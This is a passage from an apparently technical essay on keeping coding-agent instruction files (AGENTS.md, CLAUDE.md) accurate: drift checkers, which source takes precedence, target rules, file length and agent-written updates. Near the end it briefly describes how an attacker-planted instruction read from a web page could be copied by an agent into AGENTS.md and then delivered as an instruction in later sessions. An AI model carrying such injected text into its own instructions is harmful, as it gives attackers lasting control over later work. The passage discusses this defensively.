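A failed test could mean that the description is wrong or that the model wrote a bad test. CASCADE therefore asks the model to write the method again from its description, without seeing the original code, and runs the same tests on the new version. It reports a mismatch only if at least one test fails on the old code and passes on the new, and no test does the opposite.

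Kiecker and colleagues evaluated this on 71 descriptions that developers had later corrected, along with the 71 corrected versions:

| Version of CASCADE | Wrong descriptions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 41 | 27 |
| Tests, checked against rewritten code | 15 | 2 |

The second step removes almost all the false alarms, but also most of the correct reports. CASCADE's precision was 88% in this test, where half the descriptions were wrong. When only a tenth were wrong, precision fell to 39%, because there were many more correct descriptions that it could wrongly flag.

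The fall continues as errors become rarer. CASCADE caught 21% of the wrong descriptions and raised false alarms on 31 of 814 correct ones, or 3.8%. If 2% of descriptions were wrong, close to the rate for paths in instruction files, the share of reports that were right would be:

`(0.02 × 0.21) ÷ (0.02 × 0.21 + 0.98 × 0.038) ≈ 0.10`

Nine of ten reports would then be false alarms. Any checker's precision depends on the share of errors in the sample, so a precision figure means little without that share.

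Asking the model directly whether a description matched the code worked less well. When a tenth of the descriptions were wrong, 10% to 20% of the mismatches it reported were real, depending on the wording of the question and how much code it was given. These tests used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model now well behind the leading ones, so current models may do considerably better, both alone and within CASCADE.

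CASCADE led to 13 reports to maintainers of real Java, C# and Rust projects, who have fixed 10 of the problems. A failed test shows that the documentation and the code disagree, but not which one to change. Sometimes the code was at fault, as in Bogus, a C# library for generating test data. Its documentation said a method would return a random number between any two limits, but the method crashed when the lower limit was very high.

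CASCADE would have to be adapted for instruction files because it expects a description of a single method. A model could write tests for line 6 of the shop's instruction file, but the second step would require rebuilding the shop's entire codebase from its description, so a developer would have to review the tests instead.

Streed describes a more flexible check at Prefect, in which a model compares the instructions with the code. A Claude Code skill examines the code changes on a branch and looks for statements in AGENTS.md files that no longer match the code. It checks whether the named files and patterns still exist, whether the rules still hold, and whether the guidance is worth including. When it finds drift, an automated workflow opens a pull request with corrections.

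Such a check can handle sentences that no fixed rule covers, including line 6. A model that saw the order download registered before `checkPermissions` might connect that to the line. Streed gives no figures for how often the check is right or what it misses. Automatic corrections are also risky for target rules. In Streed's example, three modules now break a ban on importing from `_internal`, and "either the rule or the code needs to change". If the model rewrites the ban to match the modules but the team still wants it, a reviewer has to catch the mistake.

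### Whether a statement's sources have changed

Another approach, called a provenance check, is to track the evidence for a statement instead of testing the statement itself. Someone records which files or decisions support the statement, and a program reports when any of them changes.

Gholinejad's OSTEON does this for each paragraph, list item or table row that names its sources. When a person approves the text, OSTEON stores a digest of each source, a short code that changes if the source's content does. At the start of a session, it computes the digests again and flags every statement with a changed source. It also reports the share flagged:

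`flagged statements ÷ statements with recorded sources`

A flagged line needs to be checked again, but it may still be true. Suppose the shop records `src/server.ts`, the file that registers its pages, as the source for line 6. The commit that adds the order download changes that file, so the next session begins with a warning about line 6, which no name search would have produced. But the same warning would appear if a developer had only corrected a comment in `src/server.ts` or added a properly protected page.

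If most warnings are harmless, people may start approving them without looking. Gholinejad acknowledges that the number of warnings may grow with the number of code changes, and leaves open whether recording sources for small pieces of text will keep warnings manageable. Narrower sources would help. For example, the shop could move the registration of its middleware and pages into a separate file, so that other changes to the server don't trigger a warning about line 6.

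A provenance check also depends on the first approval being correct. Line 4, the import ban, was wrong from the start. If its author had approved it without looking at the catalogue's imports, OSTEON would have stored the digests of code that already broke the rule and then reported nothing until that code changed. The check also skips statements without recorded sources. Practical experience with it is limited, since Gholinejad did not use it in developing OSTEON itself.

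### When to run the checks

| Moment | What a check can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Someone writes or edits a line | Errors that are there from the start | Lines that later code changes make false |
| Someone proposes a code change | Lines that the change makes false | Older errors, if the check reports only new mismatches |
| A session starts | Anything that is still wrong | Errors that agents have already acted on |

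Most tools for catching drift run only after the code changes, but the evidence supports checking earlier too. More than half of the real path errors in Ghimire and Damian's study, and most of the broken dependency rules, were wrong from the start.

Checking a line as someone writes it produces more false alarms, because most paths that have never existed are not errors, but the author is there to resolve them. A person who has just typed `config/local.json` knows whether it is a mistake or a file that each user creates, which someone else would have to work out six months later.

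Checking each code change gives the best chance of catching stale lines, because developers in Ghimire and Damian's study usually either fixed a path in the commit that made it stale or never fixed it. The check has to run even on pull requests that don't change the instruction file, like the shop's.

A check at the start of a session catches what the other two missed, including changes that someone merged without running either check. It has to be fast, and there may be nobody available to judge a flag. The harness could still pass the flag to the agent along with the line, so the agent knows to compare the line with the code before relying on it.

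### Checks for the web shop's six lines

Each of the shop's lines can have a check, although the one for line 5 measures progress instead of truth:

| Line | Check | On the day of writing | After the commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Handler folder | Every handler that the server registers comes from `src/api/` | Passes | Fails |
| 2. Test command | The command in the file runs, and runs at least the expected number of tests | Passes | Passes |
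| 3. Logging | Production code logs only with `console.log` | Passes | Fails |
| 4. Import ban | No file in `src/catalog/` imports from `src/payments/` | Fails | Fails |
| 5. `axios` | No more than eight files import `axios` | Passes | Passes |
| 6. Permissions | Every page refuses a user who lacks permission | Passes | Fails |

A path check for line 1 would be simpler and would catch this move, but it would pass if the folder still existed and held something else. The check in the table looks up where the handlers are, so it tests the line's description of the folder.

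The check for line 4 is most useful when someone first writes the line, because it fails immediately and the writer learns about the existing import. They can then decide whether the ban was a mistake or a goal. If it was a goal, the team can record that import as a known exception and let the check fail only on new ones.

The check for line 5 allows the eight files that still use `axios` but not a ninth. The team lowers the limit each time someone converts a file, and the migration is complete when the limit reaches zero. A program can't check whether the team still wants to finish the migration.

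Line 6 covers every request, so its check has to cover every page. A test with a fixed list of addresses would miss any page that someone forgot to add to the list. The test should get the list from the running server:

```
for (const route of listRoutes(app)) {
  if (publicRoutes.includes(route.path)) continue;
  const reply = await send(app, route, { user: userWithoutPermissions });
  expect(reply.status).toBe(403);  // 403 means "forbidden"
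}
```

Here `listRoutes` returns every page registered with the web framework, and `publicRoutes` lists the pages anyone may open, such as the login page. On the commit that adds the order download, the test fails at `/export/orders`. The developer must then protect the page or add it to `publicRoutes`, where a reviewer can see the decision. If an agent later adds `/export/addresses` in the same place, the test fails again, even if the agent relied on line 6.

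The test needs valid sample data for pages whose address includes something like an order number, or the server may reject the request for another reason. It also covers only one kind of user. It would not detect whether a customer with permission to view orders could open someone else's order.

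## Which source should win, and what is worth writing down

Automated checks help only with errors they can find. Teams can also limit the harm from undetected errors by telling agents which source to follow when the file and the code disagree, or by writing down less that can become false. Experiments support adding a sentence about which source takes precedence when a convention is stale, and stating in a written rule that it overrides older code. Most recommendations about file length, ownership and upkeep are untested.

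### What "the code wins" does to a migration

With the precedence sentence, agents in Xu and Wu's experiment matched the existing code in about nine of ten choices. But the instruction file was the outdated source in all of the experiment's projects. In line 5 of the web shop's file, the instruction is current and the code is outdated: "Call other services with `fetch`, not `axios`; we are phasing `axios` out." Eight files still use `axios`, and the team wants to reduce that number.

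Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a page that gets delivery times from a courier. The documentation specifies `fetch`, the neighbouring delivery pages use `axios`, and the precedence sentence gives priority to the code. An agent that takes that sentence literally will create a ninth file that uses `axios`. It should also report the disagreement, so a developer who reads the final reply could catch the mistake. A more careful agent might decide that "we are phasing `axios` out" explains why the old files differ. Nobody has tested which of these an agent would do.

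The code may also be inconsistent, because a half-finished migration contains both the old convention and the new one. *Precedent or Intent?* measured which examples agents copy in that situation. Its test project had three files for the resource the agent was extending and three for a related resource. The researchers told agents to follow existing conventions without naming any, and varied which files used an alternative convention.

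| Files using the alternative convention | Runs that adopted it |
|---|---|
| One of three for the same resource | 21% |
| Two of three for the same resource | 49% |
| All three for the same resource | 96% |
| All three for the related resource | 4% |

Agents mostly copied the nearest code. In one setting, moving two examples to different files for the same resource raised adoption from 0 of 15 runs to all 15. If the shop had converted its order pages to `fetch` but not its delivery pages, an agent adding a delivery page would probably use `axios`.

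Existing code can also be wrong. An agent adding a download page to the shop would leave out the permission check whether it followed line 6 or copied the code for the order download, so giving either source priority would not prevent this error.

### Four policies compared

| Policy | Line 3, stale logging rule | Line 5, `axios` | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| File wins | Wrong: uses `console.log` | Right: uses `fetch` | Yes, as agents' usual behaviour |
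| Code wins | Right: uses the logging module | Possibly wrong: copies `axios` | Only on stale conventions |
| Stop and ask | Right if the agent asks and someone answers | Right on the same condition | Not on conflicts between file and code |
| Code wins except for marked targets | Right | Right if the agent recognises the mark | No |

The choice between the first two policies depends on how often the code is right when the file and the code disagree. If the code is right in a fraction *p* of conflicts, an agent that always follows the file is wrong in *p* of them, and an agent that always follows the code is wrong in 1 − *p*. Following the code is therefore better when *p* is above one half.

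Nobody has measured *p* for conventions, and it probably differs between kinds of statement. It is close to 1 for paths, because listing a folder in the instruction file does not make it exist. Dependency rules are less clear. Several of the broken rules confirmed by Ghimire and Damian described a migration, and an agent that copied the existing code in those cases would work against the team.

Xu and Wu suggest that harness makers put the precedence rule in the system prompt, where it would reach every user. But it would also reach every project in the middle of a migration. They suggest that model makers train models to obey rules such as "Run the tests before you commit", but to check descriptions such as "We use print for progress messages" against the code. However, teams often word descriptions as orders, so a model would have to tell the two apart.

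An agent can stop and ask instead of guessing which source to follow, but it first has to notice the conflict and decide that it deserves a question. *CONTRA* (2026), which studies clarifying questions in code generation, reports that models left to decide for themselves often miss necessary questions. Comparing several candidate programs to decide when to ask leads to many unnecessary ones. Those questions were about unclear requirements, so the results may not apply to outdated instruction files.

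Models also differ in how readily they stop. When *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* withheld every fact a task needed, Claude Opus reported being blocked in every run, Fable in six of eight, Sonnet in two, Haiku in one, and GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 in none. A policy of asking would therefore work very differently across models.

Questions also take up developers' time. Each feature in Xu and Wu's projects involved four or five conflicts, and an agent working overnight would wait until morning for the answers. A team could reserve questions for cases where a wrong guess could cause serious harm, such as by leaving out a permission check, and use a precedence rule for the rest. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly tells models to confirm doubtful instructions that could have serious consequences.

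### How to mark a target rule

A policy that exempts targets works only if agents can recognise them. Ghimire and Damian recommend stating the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change. Line 5 already gives the target and the direction, but not the exceptions. A full version might be:

```
5. Target: call other services with `fetch`.
   Exceptions: the eight files listed in `docs/axios-files.txt`.
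   Direction: we are removing `axios`. Do not add it to other files.
   Convert a listed file only if the task asks for it.
   For new code, this rule takes precedence over existing code.
```

The user-level file would need a matching exception:

```
When documentation and existing code disagree, follow the existing code,
unless the documentation marks the rule as a target.
```

The list of exceptions shows the agent that the team knows about the old files. The sentence about converting them guards against rewrites like Codex CLI's in Xu and Wu's experiment.

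The last line of the rule follows *Precedent or Intent?*, whose written rules were also worded to take priority over existing code. Besides its small test project, that study tried such a rule in four open-source projects written in Python, Go and TypeScript. All the existing code for the relevant resource used the old response format. With the rule in CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, 117 of 120 runs used the new format and passed the tests, compared with none of 120 without it.

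This is good evidence that agents can follow a target rule that conflicts with existing code, but not that the mark is necessary. The researchers did not test a rule without the claim of priority, and agents usually follow unmarked lines anyway. The mark would matter most when the user-level file also contains an instruction to follow the code, and nobody has tested the two together. Xu and Wu could test this in their 40 projects by marking half of the stale lines as targets and checking whether agents treat the two halves differently.

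Marks can also go stale. If the shop abandons the migration and leaves line 5 in place, the mark will exempt an outdated rule from the precedence sentence. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends giving each instruction an owner, a reason and a review trigger. Line 5 could be reviewed when the last file is converted, or when nobody has converted one for three months. Ghimire and Damian cite Zarzycki's finding that 74% of directives in popular repositories give no reason.

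### Short files and full files

One argument for short files is that they have fewer lines that can go stale. *Stop Using /init for AGENTS.md* (Osmani, 2026) proposes deleting every line that tells an agent something it could learn by reading the code. What remains might be an instruction to use `uv`, or a warning that three production modules still import a deprecated folder. Osmani also argues that mentioning an old technology steers agents towards it, even if only a few legacy pages use it. When agents keep making the same mistake, Osmani would first try to fix whatever is confusing in the code, then delete the line about it.

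Applied to the web shop, this test removes lines 1, 3 and 6, because an agent can find the handlers, see how they log and read the order in which the server registers its pages. Those are the three lines that later went stale. The overlap is expected, because if a code change can make a statement false, the agent could often have learned it from the code. Line 5 passes the test because an agent cannot learn from the code which library the team plans to remove.

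However, an agent may not use what it could discover. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, agents without a written standard chose the practice shown in the code in only a third of decisions. In *Precedent or Intent?*, by contrast, when all six existing files used a convention that went against the agents' habits, agents followed it in 359 of 360 runs. One likely reason is that agents in the second study were told to follow existing conventions. If so, one general instruction could replace many specific lines wherever the code is consistent. The studies used different models and tasks, so this explanation is only plausible.

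The main evidence for fuller files comes from a follow-up experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues. They removed all other documentation from their CTXBENCH projects, including Markdown files, example code and the contents of `docs/`. Generated instruction files then raised success by an average of 2.7% and outperformed the developers' own files. Osmani accepts that a generated file can help slightly in a project with no documentation.

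The gain is about four of the 138 tasks, and the experiment left out Claude Code to save money. The researchers also generated the instruction files before removing the documentation, so the files could include information from READMEs that the agents could no longer open. In a project that never had documentation, the generator would have only the code to work from.

A file's length may matter less than either side suggests. Gloaguen and colleagues found no clear relation between length and either success or cost. But when they removed the section on testing from generated files, GPT-5.2's cost per CTXBENCH task fell from $0.47 to $0.37, with no significant change in success. Instructions that give the agent more work seem to add more to the cost than lines it only reads.

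Kearns (2026) takes a middle position in *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*, written for the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body that OpenAI co-founded. Kearns would keep a line if knowing it would change what the agent does. For example, the AGENTS.md of the Go project Kubo tells agents to run `make build` instead of `go build`, because the project's Makefile supplies settings that the build needs. An agent could discover this by reading the Makefile, but it would first need a reason to doubt the usual command. The line therefore passes Kearns's test, though it would fail a strict reading of Osmani's.

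The trials behind this dispute used files that had not had time to go stale, so they provide little evidence of how much work upkeep takes. A file with 40 path claims would have one go stale about every two and a half months at the rate Ghimire and Damian measured. Path claims in folder diagrams, which advocates of short files would cut first, went stale more slowly than other path claims (0.70 versus 1.08 per 100 claim-months), but teams fixed a smaller share of the stale ones (55% versus 63%).

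Short files also carry a risk. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a file with no measurable average benefit might still prevent a rare destructive action, and that a limited set of test tasks would not reveal this benefit. A warning against running a script on the live database could be worth keeping for that reason.

It is also hard to know when to delete a line. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (2026) studies this problem by having a model maintain a list of directives for an assistant. Each round tests only some of the hidden requirements, so a round without failures does not prove that any directive is unnecessary. Developers face the same problem when a rule seems to have no effect, but if someone recorded the reason for it, they at least know what might go wrong without it.

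### What Anthropic and OpenAI advise

Xu and Wu report that, as of October 2026, Anthropic's documentation recommends that users periodically review their instruction files and remove outdated lines. It explains what happens when two instruction files conflict, but not what happens when a file conflicts with the code. OpenAI's Model Spec comes closer to a precedence policy, because it excludes instructions that the model suspects are mistaken.

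The two companies' commands for generating a file also differed when Gloaguen and colleagues tested them. Codex's command prompted the agent to write an overview of the repository, while Claude Code's prompted it to write only a high-level one and not to list parts an agent could easily discover. All the files Sonnet 4.5 generated contained an overview anyway.

### One shared file or several

Sarajčić objects to any file that every agent loads, whatever its length, because agents in different roles need different instructions. A planning agent should question the request, an implementing agent should carry out the agreed plan, and a reviewing agent should stay independent of the implementer's reasoning. An instruction not to change the code suits a reviewer but stops an implementer from working. Kogen, Sarajčić's own product, therefore gives each role separate instructions.

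This objection is strongest for rules of conduct. A description such as line 1 is true or false whatever the agent's role, and putting it in three files would create three copies to update. Separate instructions might still help with line 6, because a reviewing agent that never received it would have less reason to assume that the middleware protected a new page. Sarajčić reports no test of either arrangement. Sarajčić and Kearns agree that enforceable rules belong in tools, such as a formatter or an import check.

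Many projects keep several instruction files because their coding tools look for different file names. Shanto and colleagues found two or more formats in 42.2% of the more popular repositories that had any instruction file, and in 21.6% of the less popular ones. They also compared 386 pairs of sections that covered the same subject in different formats. In 16.1% of the pairs, the guidance differed enough to change what an agent would do. In the location-tracking app Dawarich, for instance, AGENTS.md specifies the formatter Prettier for checking JavaScript, while CLAUDE.md specifies Biome.

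Some of these differences may be intentional, because half of the pairs applied to different folders or components. Accidental differences are easy to miss, because AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files in the same repository typically covered almost the same subjects but shared fewer than a third of their headings. A developer who updates the "Running tests" section in one file may not notice "Test commands" in the other.

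If one instruction file points to another, the project doesn't need a second copy of the instructions. VS Code's AGENTS.md, for example, refers agents to the project's Copilot instructions. But if the harness does not load the referenced file automatically, the agent has to open it, and the contents arrive as tool output, which may carry less weight than instructions the harness loads itself. A script that writes every tool's file from one source avoids that problem, as long as continuous integration rejects edits to the copies. No study has compared these arrangements.

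A script can also generate individual sections from the code. The shop could build its list of `axios` files this way, so that the exceptions in line 5 stay current without anyone editing them. Generating a section is less useful when an agent could easily run the same search itself.

Asking a model to write a section is riskier. Shanto and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini generate instruction files, using similar files as examples, and compared 278 sections with what developers had written. 19.4% fully preserved the developers' intent, 61.2% preserved part of it, and 19.4% were missing. Current models are far more capable and would probably do better, but no model can work out from the code alone that the shop plans to drop `axios`.

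### Owners and agents as maintainers

On average across the four formats Shanto and colleagues studied, only 18.8% of files contained information about ownership or contacts. Yet each file's most active contributor made about nine in ten of its recorded changes, so one person usually looks after it. Naming that person would tell others whom to ask about a doubtful line. But an owner who reviews only edits to the file would miss commits like the shop's, so the owner also needs a trigger linked to the code, such as a failed check.

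An agent that changes the code is well placed to update the instruction file in the same commit, because it knows what changed. If it moves the handlers to `src/routes/`, for example, it knows both the old path and the new one. Ghimire and Damian suggest that such edits may be one reason teams often fix paths as soon as they move the code, although they did not measure how many fixes came from agents. Agents do not reliably make these corrections on their own. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, no agent corrected the stale line or suggested a correction.

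There is limited evidence on how accurate agent-written files are. Ghimire and Damian could not find 4.9% of the paths named in files that an agent visibly helped to create, compared with 5.5% in other files. They did not remove false alarms separately for each group, so the small difference means little. In three projects, agent-assisted commits added both a dependency rule and some of the code that broke it.

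How much review an agent's update needs depends on what it changes:

| Agent's update | What can confirm it | Risk if nobody reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects a moved path | A path check | The new path exists but is the wrong one |
| Replaces a command | Running it and counting the tests | It runs only some of the tests |
| Changes a convention to match the code | A search of the code | The old line was a target |
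| Changes a statement about security | A test of every page | The file now describes a bug as intended |

The last risk can arise even when the update is accurate. Suppose an agent notices that the order download bypasses the permission check and changes line 6 to "Middleware checks permissions on every request except downloads". The next agent will then treat unprotected downloads as the shop's policy. A path correction that passes its check could reasonably skip review, but a person should decide whether to change line 6 or the code.

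Unreviewed updates also give text more authority than it had before. An agent might read a misleading comment, or an instruction that an attacker planted on a web page, and record it in AGENTS.md. In the next session, the harness would deliver the same text as an instruction.

*CANNBot-CAKE* (2026), a system in which agents develop low-level programs for Ascend AI chips, keeps people in charge of this step. One agent continuously reads test results, compares them with a shared knowledge base and looks for stale rules. It can add notes directly to the knowledge base, with links to the supporting test runs, but marks them as awaiting human review. For changes to the repository, it opens an issue or a pull request, and maintainers decide whether the evidence is good enough to merge the change.
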